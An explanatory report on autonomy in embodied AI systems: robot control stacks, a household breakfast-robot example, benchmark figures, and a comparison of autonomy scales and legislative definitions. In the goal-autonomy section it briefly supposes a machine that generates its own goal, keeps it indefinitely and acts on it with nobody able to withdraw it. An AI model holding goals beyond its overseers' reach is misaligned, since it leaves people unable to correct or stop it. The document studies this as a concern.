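# Autonomy in embodied AI systems: how it is defined and measured, and what it means for oversight and liability

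## How an embodied AI system turns a request into movement

An embodied AI system is a machine with sensors and actuators (motors, grippers, wheels) in which an AI model chooses the physical behaviour. Self-driving taxis and the humanoid robots that several companies now offer for homes are examples. The definition excludes chatbots, which have no body, and most factory robots, which repeat a programmed movement. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) place embodied systems where robotics and software agents overlap, and concede that the name is partly marketing for a field that builds on decades of ordinary robotics. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) defines the related term "physical AI" as systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback.

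Writing about embodied AI systems often conflates automation, intelligence and autonomy. Automation means that a machine does a task a person would otherwise do. Intelligence is the ability to work out what to do in situations that nobody scripted. Autonomy is independence, which can mean acting without human help or setting one's own goals. A welding arm can work a whole shift without human help, yet be unable to handle a situation it wasn't programmed for. A language model controlling a robot can plan a breakfast, including when to cook each item, and still need a person to pick up what the robot drops.

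### A robot that makes breakfast

One example is a two-armed household robot that makes breakfast in a flat an elderly woman shares with her son. It fetches cups, pours juice, brews coffee and carries things to the table. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) uses the same meal as its example because breakfast contains jobs of very different size, from picking up one cup to a standing role in which the robot looks after the meal every day. The resident's age also matters. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine humanoids carrying coffee to frail residents of a care home in 2036. They calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes a day.

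Several people and firms are involved in the breakfast example. The maker builds the robot, and the model supplier, often a different company, provides its AI model. The operator is the person or company that runs the robot day to day and can stop it; in this example, it is a rental firm that runs a whole fleet. The principal is the person on whose behalf the robot acts and who can revoke its mandate, meaning its authorization to act for him. Here that is the son, who signed the contract. The user is whoever is making a request, which on most mornings is his mother. A bystander, such as a visiting nurse or a neighbour's child, has no part in the arrangement but can still be harmed. One person may hold several of these roles. If the mother had bought the robot and run it herself, she would be operator, principal and user.

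### The control stack

An embodied AI system turns a spoken request into movement through a control stack, a set of programs arranged in layers that work at very different speeds. Grid Robotics distinguishes three layers.

The lowest layer is a real-time controller that keeps the body stable and makes the joints follow their targets. For example, it can keep a humanoid balanced or turn a desired hand position into joint angles for an arm. It runs on the robot itself, roughly 50 to 1,000 times a second, and enforces the body's limits without waiting for the layers above it.

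The middle layer consists of skills, which are bounded abilities such as walking to a place, finding an object in a camera image or grasping a handle. Engineers program some skills and train others from data. One important kind of trained skill is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. Perlo and colleagues describe VLAs as treating control as next-token prediction, in which the model generates the next small piece of movement much as a chatbot generates the next piece of a sentence. Movement skills update their commands about 5 to 200 times a second, with Dyna Robotics' Dyna-2 near the slow end and Helix, from the Californian robot company Figure, at the fast end. A single call to a skill can involve several steps. To grasp a cup, the software may have to find the cup's outline, choose where to hold it, plan a path for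 the arm and follow that path.

The top layer is a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data that can perform many tasks without separate training for each. It interprets the request, chooses the next skill and checks whether the last one worked. A layer of ordinary software around the model, called the harness, combines camera images, body readings and stored notes into the model's input. The harness also keeps the plan and the memory, and makes the skills available to the model as tools it can call.

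This top layer has no fixed rate. A large general model may take several seconds to tens of seconds per decision. According to figures compiled by Grid Robotics, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 7.7 seconds per decision on the hardest routes of RT-Safe, a simulated city-navigation test, and 18.56 seconds per call in another test where it sent movement commands directly. When Astra generated the reference motions for a walking robot, each call took 39.86 seconds on average. Half a minute of walking needed 250 calls, or about two and three-quarter hours of computing, and the simulator was paused during that time.

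A robot's surroundings can change while its model is still computing a response. People begin to tighten their grip about 74 milliseconds after an object starts to slip, but a model that takes ten seconds to respond would be too late to save a falling cup. RT-Safe measured the effect of such delays across eight models. The rate of safe success on hard routes was 19.8% when the simulated world paused for each decision and 0.7% when it kept running. Collisions rose by a factor of 12.3, although the models completed about as many routes as before. The tests used simulated streets rather than homes, but they show why designers assign everything urgent to the fast layers. Grid Robotics adds an event monitor beside the stack, a small, fast program that tracks the person, the robot's body and the room. It can interrupt the foundation model, and under rules that engineers set beforehand it can slow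 or stop the robot without the model's input.

The layers are functions, and in practice a single model can perform several of them or skip one. The VLA π0.5 uses the same network to name a subtask and then produce the movements for it. Instead of using a ready-made skill, a foundation model can send targets directly to the body controller or write a short program that does the same job. Which approach works best depends on the model. On EmbodiedSkillBench, another robotics test, restricting the older model GPT-5.6-Sol to ready-made skills raised its success rate from 11% to 63% but lowered Astra's from 92% to 61%.

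### Following the red cup

The resident, already at the table, says, "Bring me the red cup." The foundation model combines this request with information stored in the harness, such as where the cups usually stand, and plans four steps: find the cup, grasp it, carry it, and set it down in front of her. A perception skill locates a red cup on the shelf. The harness records which cup it is, where it stands, and when the camera captured it. The grasp skill then starts, and the arm reaches out.

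Then she changes her mind and asks for the blue one. The event monitor detects the new request and interrupts the model. The new goal conflicts with what the arm is doing, so sending a new command at once would be dangerous. Cancelling a movement has three stages: the harness requests it, the skill accepts it, and the arm comes to rest. The harness has to confirm that the arm has stopped and that the body is in a posture it can hold before it sends anything that conflicts with the old command. The robot then looks at the shelf again, since its earlier view is seconds old, and the model makes a new plan for the blue cup.

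The second grasp finishes and the skill returns a success signal, but the wrist camera shows the blue cup still on the shelf. The fingers closed as commanded but missed because the cup's handle hid the target point. The robot checks the success signal against the camera image, so it doesn't go on to the table without the cup. It then looks at the cup from another side and tries a different grip, because the same grip would probably miss again.

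Grid Robotics breaks the check after each step into four questions. Did the skill accept the command? Has the movement ended? Did the intended physical effect occur? Does that effect give the person what she wanted? For the missed grasp, the answers are yes, yes, no and no. If the robot had ignored the interjection and successfully delivered the red cup, they would have been yes, yes, yes and no. Some answers can also change after a check. The robot could drop the cup after grasping it, so it needs to keep checking that the cup is still in its hand all the way to the table.

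### Why a kitchen is harder than a code base

Software agents also act, look at the result and act again, and they do this very well on programming tasks. Four properties of physical work make the same loop less dependable for a robot.

A robot has to infer the state of its surroundings from partial, noisy signals that are already out of date when it acts on them, whereas a coding agent can read exactly what is in a file. Cameras do not show weight, friction or how hard the fingers are pressing, so some makers add touch sensors. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that the hands of NEO, a home humanoid from 1X, have tactile sensing and force control. Current models are also poor at recognizing when they lack the information to answer a question. On AbstainEQA, a test that includes questions no one could answer from the available view, the best frontier model recognized 42.79%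 of the unanswerable questions, compared with 91.17% for people.

Physical outcomes are hard to verify. A programmer can check code in seconds by running a test suite, but checking whether a robot has laid a table requires a person or a machine to look at it. AI models that judge whether a robot has succeeded tend to report success when what they see is ambiguous. Robots' own controllers also rely on outside confirmation more than their scores suggest. When researchers removed the messages telling two systems that they had succeeded on ten tasks from RoboDojo, a simulated manipulation benchmark, the systems' mean scores fell from 83.2 to 63.5 and from 42.0 to 26.1. Fifty episodes is a small sample, but the drop is large for both systems.

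Many of a robot's actions, such as smashing a cup or scalding a hand, cannot be undone the way a programmer can restore an earlier version of code. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it has not reasoned about what happens next. Repeating a command is also risky, though software designers can often remove that risk in their own systems. If a command to pour juice times out, the juice may or may not be in the glass, and a robot that repeats the command without looking may pour it twice. The important safety checks therefore have to come before the movement, and the hard limits on force and speed have to sit below the foundation model, where they still hold if the model is wrong.

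A robot's body also changes with use. Over hours of operation, its motors heat up and the voltage sags under load, so a command that lifted a kettle at eight may produce a weaker or later movement at noon. Cameras also shift in their mounts and gripper pads wear, so a robot that passed its factory tests may perform differently a year later. In a simulated study cited by Grid Robotics, researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the hardware and set-up, including camera mounting, calibration, actuator strength and gripper pads. Under the most severe changes, the pooled success rate of eight VLAs fell from 93.2% to 50.9%.

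### What is in use in late 2026

Most robots at work today belong to an older generation of single-purpose machines that paint car bodies or assemble circuit boards over and over. About five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. Almost 250,000 professional service robots were sold that year, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, along with 34.2 million consumer robots, mainly for household chores, according to an IFR release on LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). More capable machines include self-driving taxis in big cities, warehouse robots that sort goods and four-legged robots that inspect oil refineries, according to Rachman and colleagues.

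Humanoids are fewer, but their numbers are growing fast. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments so far in 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 in *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). The IFR counted only about 7,000 sales for 2025, but it excludes machines of 140 cm or less, and small models sell well. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. If that projection covers the same machines as Counterpoint's count, fourth-quarter sales would have to exceed those of the first three quarters combined. Few of these robots do tasks like making breakfast. In the first half of the year, entertainment, research, education and data collection accounted for more than 60% of shipments, guiding visitors and helping in shops for about 19%, manufacturing for 13% and logistics for 5%, according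 to 杨 (2026) in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*.

Humanoids are at an earlier stage in homes. Figure tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had not seen before, and counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. By the company's own figures, the robots succeeded in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026). NEO is already on sale for about $20,000, but according to the Russian magazine Компьютерра, an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026). This is called teleoperation, in which a person elsewhere steers the robot's movements in real time. The IFR says that current uses of humanoids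 often require it. Autonomous and teleoperated robots can look the same to the people living with them, so a buyer needs some scale of autonomy to ask which kind she has paid for.

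## Autonomy as independence from human control

Most roboticists who define autonomy mean that a robot works without human involvement. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 papers from four leading conferences and journals in human-robot interaction. Of these, 235 defined robot autonomy, explicitly or implicitly, and 178 took it to mean the absence of human involvement. Another 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle".

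Operational autonomy is how far a system carries out its work without human involvement, whoever set the goal. Kim and colleagues define it more narrowly as "the degree of human operator disinvolvement at the robot's runtime". Only involvement while the robot is running counts, so a programmer who writes out the robot's movements beforehand does not lower its autonomy, but someone who steps in to deal with a broken wheel does. The difficulty of the work does not matter. A Roomba vacuum that cleans its assigned area unaided has full operational autonomy, while a telepresence robot, which a person steers throughout, has almost none. Neither machine has goal autonomy, the separate property of choosing its own goals.

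A robot with low operational autonomy may still do a great deal. Many models of human-robot interaction treat involvement as a fixed total, so a person who does 90% of the work leaves 10% for the robot. Kim and colleagues reject this assumption and compare a teleoperated robot with a swarm of drones. Both keep a human operator busy, but the drones contribute a lot of goal-directed behaviour of their own, while the teleoperated robot contributes almost none.

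Definitions also differ over whether autonomy describes what a system can do, what its developers intend it to do, or what it does in operation. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, treat it as a capacity to operate without external guidance. Kim and colleagues look at what people do while the robot runs. Suppose the breakfast robot could lay the table alone, but the rental firm has set it to ask before every step. It has the capacity for autonomy but shows little in operation. Now suppose the maker designed it to work alone, but a technician has to free its gripper twice a morning. It is then autonomous by design but not in daily use. A buyer has most reason to care about daily use, where engineers measure autonomy by counting interventions.

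### Who decides, and who is told

The best-known scale of autonomy comes from underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Nobody at the time could build a robot that could do one-off jobs on the seabed by itself, so the practical problem was how to divide the work between a person and a computer. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten ways to divide it in a three-page table, which later authors usually shorten to ten lines.

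The choice of a cup shows how the short version works. At level 1 the resident chooses the cup and does everything else herself. At level 2 the computer lists all the cups, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it fetches the recommended cup if she approves, and at level 6 it fetches the cup unless she objects within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for her response. At level 7 it always tells her afterwards, at level 8 it tells her only if she asks, at level 9 it tells her only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores her.

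The scale therefore combines who makes the choice, whether the person can stop it, and whether she is told about it. These do not always increase together. A robot that acts immediately and reports everything is at level 7, above a robot that allows ten seconds for a veto. If the resident is asleep, she cannot use the veto, but her son may find the report useful.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later proposed replacing the single scale with a separate level of automation for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. The breakfast robot might gather and interpret its camera images without help, ask the resident to approve its choice of cup, and have a remote worker move its arm to open a stiff drawer. A single level for the whole robot would average these very different arrangements. Parasuraman and colleagues also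 warned that automation changes what people do and can give them new coordination work. For example, the son who no longer makes breakfast may have to answer the robot's questions from his office.

Researchers disagree about how well such models predict what operators will do. In a reply to the human-factors researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of his criticism of the evidence. They wrote that models built on the stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They wanted research to move from constrained artificial situations to the problems that designers of real operating environments face. The four functions clearly describe a division of labour, but they are a weaker basis for predicting how well a person will supervise a robot at a given level of automation.

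*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades software agents by the role left to the user, whoever made the initial request. At level 1 the user is an "operator", who drives the work while the agent helps on demand. (The word here does not refer to the rental firm that operates the breakfast robot.) At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and can take over at any moment. At level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for preferences and direction while it plans and acts. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or needs a password or permission for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, with a log to read and an emergency off-switch.

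Their main claim is that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that this level need not depend on what the agent can do. A very capable agent can consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only use a calculator can run unsupervised in the background all day. The second agent has high autonomy but very little power to affect anything.

Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation to find an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, the user gives approvals, then advice, then more direct help, until the agent reaches the threshold. The level corresponds to the least user involvement that was enough. This test fits their definition imperfectly because the result depends on capability as well as design, so an incompetent agent whose developers meant it to run alone would be assigned a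 low level.

They also suggest that an outside organization issue autonomy certificates, each stating the highest level at which an agent may run with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A developer who changed any of these would have to renew the certificate. This would be harder to apply to robots because wear changes a robot's body gradually, while a new software tool is added on a known date.

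### Adding the task and the surroundings

A washing machine runs a whole cycle without human help, but few people would call it highly autonomous. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007) cites this example as a reason not to measure autonomy by independence alone. The framework was developed by a group that drew on the armed forces, other government bodies and their contractors. It defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act "to achieve its goals as assigned", which means that humans still set the goals.

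ALFUS has three axes. Human independence includes how much of the plan the system generates and how much of the relevant scene it can sense. Mission complexity rises with tight deadlines, demands for precision, the number of parties that must work together, and uncertainty about what the system will need to know. Environmental complexity depends on conditions such as terrain, light, weather, radio interference and moving objects. Evaluators score a system on many measures and take a weighted average for each axis. The lowest level of the framework is remote control of a simple task in a simple environment. A system in the middle relies on its operator for about half the input, and one at the top completes the most complex missions without an operator.

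The group considered averaging the three axes into a single index but thought this would probably oversimplify. Suppose a washing machine scores 10 out of 10 for independence and 1 on each of the other axes, while a remote-controlled robot searching a collapsed building scores 1 for independence, 6 for its mission and 5 for its surroundings. With equal weights, both average 4, even though a person does none of the washing machine's work and nearly all of the robot's. During the project, the group renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability" and kept "autonomy level" for the independence axis alone.

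The ALFUS group listed how to measure a system's independence as an open issue. Another practical problem is that the framework's mission and environment axes overlap. The group also proposed that risk rises with the gap between the capability a mission requires and the capability a system has. This is a reasonable postulate, and it makes the mission and environment axes useful for safety, because the same robot may be adequate in an empty corridor and dangerous in a kitchen with a toddler in it.

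ISO 8373:2021, the international vocabulary standard for robotics, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks, based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. It has no levels of autonomy, but a note says that one can evaluate the degree of autonomy for a particular application by "the quality of decision-making and independence from human". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026), a commentary from a US think tank, quotes this note as evidence of how little guidance the standard offers. The criticism is fair, because the note combines two quantities without explaining how to compare a robot that decides well but often asks for help with one that decides badly and never asks.

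SAE J3016, SAE International's standard for automated driving, draws sharper distinctions because it covers only road vehicles. It classifies systems mainly by who drives and who provides the fallback, which means taking over or bringing the vehicle to safety when something goes wrong. At level 0, the human does all the sustained driving. At level 1, the system handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both while the human watches the road and remains responsible for the rest. A level 3 system does all the driving within its operating domain, the places and conditions for which its maker designed it, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A level 4 system provides its own fallback. It can reach a safe state, which it can hold without causing further harm and which the standard calls a minimal risk condition. A level 5 system does the same without limits on its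 operating domain.

An SAE level applies to a single driving feature, so one car can have a level 2 motorway feature and a level 4 parking feature. The level is based on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. It does not measure how well the feature performs or how large its operating domain is, so a shuttle on one fixed loop and a taxi that covers a city can both be level 4. SAE advises against using the word "autonomous", partly because people use it to mean many different things.

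J3016 also separates remote driving from remote assistance. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises or authorizes a system that still controls its own movements, for example by confirming that a taxi may pass a stopped lorry. Such help does not lower the taxi's automation level, so a fleet could call for assistance once a month or several times an hour and still be level 4.

### A scheme written for legislation

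Recent bills in the United States define the robots they cover by shape. The Humanoid ROBOT Act of 2025, which Senators Cassidy and Coons introduced over national-security concerns, applies to robots with a head, torso, arms and legs, or any configuration resembling a human silhouette. Courts would have to decide whether that includes two-armed robots on wheels. The proposed GUARD Act of 2026 covers robots that move on two or four limbs, which excludes wheeled and six-legged robots. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a wheeled robot with two arms can leak data or admit a remote intruder as easily as one that walks.

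The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026) separates a robot's body from the software that controls it. It divides physical work into motions, actions and tasks. A motion is a single physical movement, such as extending the arm. An action is a sequence of motions that accomplishes something, such as picking up a cup. A task is a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, such as laying the table. Motion planning breaks an action into motions, and action planning breaks a task into actions. A robot's level of autonomy depends on who does the planning.

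- **Non-autonomous.** A person plans both the motions and the actions, either by programming them beforehand or by steering the robot live. The control system only executes the motions. Sensors may improve how accurately it does so, but they don't change which motions it makes.
- **Low autonomy.** The control system plans its own motions and adapts them to what it senses. People have specified the possible sequences of actions in advance. Warehouse robots that steer around obstacles belong here.
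- **High autonomy.** The control system plans the actions too. It generates sequences that nobody individually specified and determines which objects to deal with. The scheme's example is a robot that someone tells to load the dishwasher and that works out what to pick up and where each item goes.

The draft definitions explicitly put teleoperation in the lowest category, including shared control in which the machine smooths out movements that a person directs. They are more useful than most scales for answering the buyer's question about NEO. Under them, the robot is non-autonomous while a worker in a headset plans its movements, however advanced its hardware.

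A bill that uses these definitions can cover robots running high-autonomy software, robots capable of running it, or the software alone. The choice has large effects because a software update can change a robot's autonomy level. A rule based on hardware capability would cover a teleoperated humanoid that might plan its own actions next year. Such a rule would need careful wording. Action planning can tolerate delay and could run on a distant server, so a robot with a modest onboard computer might be highly autonomous whenever it had a good connection.

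Some robots fit the categories badly. Suppose the resident directs a robot one action at a time, telling it to pick up the cup, then bring it to her, then put it down. The robot plans its own motions, so it isn't non-autonomous, but it doesn't generate the sequence of actions, so it isn't highly autonomous. It doesn't meet the definition of low autonomy either, because that requires the possible sequences to exist in advance and she is making hers up as she goes. The scheme's informal description suggests low autonomy, and a drafter could fix the definition's wording. A harder case is a single neural network that turns "clear the table" directly into movement. It may contain no separate action plan, in which case a court would have to infer the level of autonomy from the robot's behaviour.

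The scheme also leaves out supervision. A robot that writes its own plan counts as highly autonomous whether it acts on the plan immediately or waits for a person to approve each step. This may be acceptable for a law about what software can do, but for a law about who could have prevented an accident, whether a person was supervising the robot is the most relevant fact.

China published a national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied intelligence in 2026. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, describes it as a framework of technical and industrial priorities in six areas. Liu does not mention autonomy levels or say whether any of the standards grades autonomy. Liu does mention safety classification, but that would differ from grading autonomy, because a heavy arm that repeats a script can be more dangerous than a light robot that plans its own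 work.

### Four machines on six scales

The same machine can get very different grades on different scales. The factory arm repeats a programmed weld all shift. The robot vacuum maps a flat, plans its route, returns to its dock and alerts its owner if it gets stuck. The robotaxi drives itself within one city and can ask remote staff for advice, but they cannot steer it. The household robot makes breakfast, usually under the control of its own models, with a teleoperator available for difficult jobs. Some of the grades below come from published examples, such as the vacuum's full operational autonomy. The others come from applying each definition, and the ALFUS entries are rough judgements.

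| Scale | Factory arm | Robot vacuum | Robotaxi | Household robot | What settles the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational autonomy, Kim and colleagues | Full while it runs | Full until it gets stuck | High, with a reduction for each call for help | High alone, near zero under teleoperation | Human involvement at runtime |
| Ten levels, Sheridan and Verplank | 1 | 7 | 7 in ordinary driving, 5 when it seeks permission | 5 to 7 alone, 1 under teleoperation | Who decides, who can stop it, who is told |
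| ALFUS, NIST: independence, mission, environment | High, low, low | High, low, medium | High, high, high | Medium, high, high | Independence, with task and surroundings as context |
| SAE J3016 | Does not apply | Does not apply | 4 | Does not apply | Who drives, who provides the fallback |
| Three levels, Foundation for American Innovation | Non-autonomous | Low | Excluded | High alone, non-autonomous under teleoperation | Who plans motions and actions |
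| User roles, Feng and colleagues | Does not apply | 4 | 5 for the passenger, 4 if remote staff count as users | 3 or 4 | What the user has to do |

The definitions differ most on the factory arm. Kim and colleagues count only the human work done while the machine runs. The programming is finished by then, so the arm has full operational autonomy. The Foundation for American Innovation counts the programmer's work as planning, and because the programmer planned everything, the arm has no operational autonomy by its definition. Sheridan and Verplank's ladder similarly ranks the arm low because people made all the decisions before the shift began. The first definition suits a factory manager working out how many staff she needs on the night shift, while the second suits a legislator worried about robots doing things that nobody foresaw.

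For the robotaxi, the disagreement is about which human counts. Feng and colleagues would define the passenger as the user because she asked for the journey. She has almost nothing to do, so the taxi ranks near the top of their scale. The remote staff who help it past an obstacle are not users, so their work is left out of the grade unless someone decides to include it. SAE J3016 also leaves this work out, but on the grounds that remote advice is neither driving nor fallback. The think tank's scheme does not grade the taxi because it excludes motor vehicles, drones and watercraft, on the expectation that separate rules will govern them.

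A scale based on the user's experience also does not distinguish an autonomous home robot from one controlled by a hidden teleoperator. Suppose a resident asks for her cup at breakfast, and a worker in another city steers the robot that brings it. Her role is that of a level 5 observer, even though the robot plans nothing. To find out whether the robot is autonomous, she would have to ask how much of the work people do, including people she never sees.

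The household robot's grade also changes from minute to minute. It may carry a cup alone at 8:00, ask permission to use the hob at 8:05, and hand over to a teleoperator at 8:10 when a drawer sticks. Under the think tank's scheme, it would move from high autonomy to non-autonomous and back. The draft definitions contain no rule for choosing among these grades. A regulator could classify the robot by its most autonomous mode, the mode it uses most, or the mode in use when an accident happens, and would get different answers.

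### Whether levels are worth having

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy altogether. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, wrote the report after reviewing many Pentagon-funded studies. The task force argued that a mission contains many functions, some running at the same time, and that people and computers may divide each one differently, so a system can be at several levels at once. The breakfast robot, for example, is at more than one level when it keeps its own balance while a person chooses the cup.

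The board also thought that levels of autonomy had done practical harm. Sheridan's taxonomy described how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, but military planners had turned it into a development roadmap, with each level as a milestone. Designers then concentrated on what the computer could do and neglected what the computer and operator could do together, which produced brittle systems that needed extra staff to cover the gaps. The board proposed that designers instead state explicitly which functions go to the computer and which to a person, in each phase of a mission and at each level of command. It also recommended that they examine the trade-offs. For example, a plan that is optimal in familiar conditions may fail badly in unfamiliar ones.

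*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) gives another reason why machines can't be ranked on a single scale of autonomy. It splits autonomy into self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness. Some of their capabilities for acting alone went unused, because a mistake would have been so costly that a large team of engineers micromanaged them. A home robot that its owner leaves alone with a task beyond its abilities has more self-directedness than self-sufficiency, which Bradshaw and colleagues call over-trust. Neither the rovers nor the home robot can be called more autonomous overall.

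They also stressed that self-sufficiency depends on circumstances. A thermostat does its small job well indoors but would fail as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Even a Navy SEAL, whom most people would call highly autonomous, relies on his team and on the wider mission. The board had made the same point by comparing machines with troops, who aren't fully autonomous either.

These two verdicts are connected. Bradshaw and colleagues wrote in response to the board's report, which had itself cited work by David Woods, a co-author of their essay. Both documents rest on expert judgement and experience with military and space systems, and neither compares projects that used levels with similar projects that did not. Their claim that levels caused brittle designs is therefore plausible but hard to check. There is much better support for their claim that autonomy varies with the function, the task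 and the moment, which the four machines also support.

One argument for dividing autonomy into levels is that they help people make decisions. *Autonomy Measures for Robots* (Huang, Messina and colleagues, 2004), an early paper from the ALFUS project, observed that a general deciding whether to deploy scout vehicles may want only a number from 1 to 10. Test engineers need to know which missions and environments the vehicles must handle. *Autonomy levels*, a course text from roboticlab.eu, adds that levels can be used to apply different regulations to different systems and to forecast a system's performance when planning a mission. A continuum with no dividing lines is of little help to a purchaser deciding whether to accept a delivery, or to anyone deciding whether a law covers a given machine.

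The board's objections apply less to this use, because the board was writing mainly about engineering design, where a level is a poor guide to what to build next. A statute that attaches a duty to robots that plan their own actions does not dictate how engineers divide work between a person and a machine. J3016 also avoids much of the criticism, because it grades one feature doing one job in a stated domain and does not rate the whole vehicle's intelligence.

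One drawback of thresholds is that people will design their products around them. A maker that wanted to stay in the low-autonomy category could write thousands of action sequences in advance and let the software pick among them. An operator could appoint someone to approve every plan without reading any. Feng and colleagues describe a similar problem with software agents, where an agent that needs only one simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none, although the two sit at different levels.

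The critics are right to object to a general autonomy score, but some threshold is still needed, as the users of levels argue. A threshold can meet both concerns if it specifies the function, the operating domain and the people whose involvement counts as human control. The son would learn very little from the label "Level 4 home robot". A contract could instead state that the robot carries dishes and makes coffee in this flat without anyone steering it, that it asks his mother before using the hob, and that the rental firm will report every minute in which a remote worker controls the arms.

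## Who sets the goal, and how long it lasts

Goal autonomy is the extent to which a system itself, rather than a person with authority over it, determines which goals it pursues. A household robot may be making breakfast because the resident asked for it a minute ago, because her son gave it the job for the year, or because its software produced a goal that nobody gave it. The robot could work equally independently in all three cases, but its goal autonomy differs. A contract can therefore state exactly which jobs the robot does without help and still not specify why it does them.

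People often contrast machines that execute requests with machines that pursue persistent goals of their own. This contrast combines four questions:

- Where did the goal come from?
- How long does it last?
- Does the system start work unprompted?
- Can anyone still withdraw the goal?

If each of the four questions has two possible answers, there are sixteen combinations. When the resident requests the red cup, she sets the goal, it ends when she has the cup, the robot starts because she asked, and she can change her mind. People worry about the opposite combination, in which a machine generates its own goal, keeps it indefinitely, and acts on it without prompting, and nobody can take the goal away. Most robots people want to build fall among the other fourteen.

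Who sets a system's goal, how long the goal lasts and whether people can change or withdraw it all vary independently. A thermostat keeps the same goal for years, but a person chose the temperature and can change it at any time. A research robot might choose an object to investigate and switch to another after ten minutes, so it sets its own goals but keeps each one only briefly. A space probe that has lost radio contact still has the goal its engineers gave it, but they can no longer withdraw it.

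The word "persistent" can hide these differences. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "persistent autonomous AI" for software agents that keep their files, notes and reusable procedures from one job to the next, but whose purpose is still to turn a user's intent into finished work.

### From a single grasp to a standing role

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* sets out a four-level ladder of delegable work, which ranks robots by how much responsibility they can reliably carry alone. Each level includes those below it.

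At the primitive level, the robot carries out one local skill, such as picking up a cup, and checks that it worked. At the task level, it combines skills to deliver something complete, such as a served cup of coffee, and deals with failures until the result is acceptable. At the workflow level, it coordinates tasks that depend on one another. Breakfast for four is a workflow because the eggs and the porridge may need the same hob, and the toast shouldn't go cold while the coffee brews. At the role level, the robot looks after breakfast every day, around the household's schedules and preferences. This standing role continues after each meal until it expires or someone withdraws it. No robot is known to have held such a role in an unstructured setting without human repair.

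The first three levels differ mainly in the size of the job, whereas a role has no finishing point. Someone can judge a breakfast workflow by looking at the table, but needs weeks or months to judge a role. A robot that makes a hundred good breakfasts on request has completed a hundred workflows without holding a role, because a person had to remember to ask each time. To hold the role, it would have to know that the son leaves early on Tuesdays and notice on Thursday that the coffee won't last the weekend. It would also have to use that knowledge to organize its work, not just store it.

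A higher level isn't always harder. Keeping one person's coffee machine filled is a role, but it is probably easier than serving breakfast to forty hotel guests, which is a workflow. The ladder's creators therefore recommend that any claim to have reached a level also state how long the work lasted, how complex it was and how large an area it covered, from a single workbench to a site with several buildings.

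The ladder measures delegated responsibility, so even a robot at the top is doing work that a person gave it and can take back. It could reach that level without any goal autonomy. A laboratory arm that picks its next object out of built-in curiosity would choose its own goals even at the lowest level.

### Deciding whether to act at all

A robot that only answers requests relies on a person to decide whether there is anything to do, but a robot in a standing role has to decide this for itself many times a day. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this the activation problem and separates it from the problem of doing a job well. The system must decide whether, when and how to act, and its options include asking, reminding, continuing to watch, postponing, calling for help and deliberately doing nothing.

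Ferreira's example is a personal assistant that receives three signals close together. An important workplace system has issued an urgent warning, relatives keep sending messages about something happening at school, and a health monitor reports that the user has been still for hours. The work warning should come first, unless the messages say that a child is on the way to hospital. An assistant that interrupted the user for each signal would have noticed all three without judging which mattered.

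Ferreira distinguishes three ways behaviour can begin. Commanded behaviour serves an instruction, which must come from someone with authority over the system, be addressed to it, and call for action now. Triggered behaviour follows automatically from a fixed condition, as when a coffee machine switches on at seven. Proactive behaviour begins without a current instruction, because the system has assessed the situation and determined that it warrants a decision.

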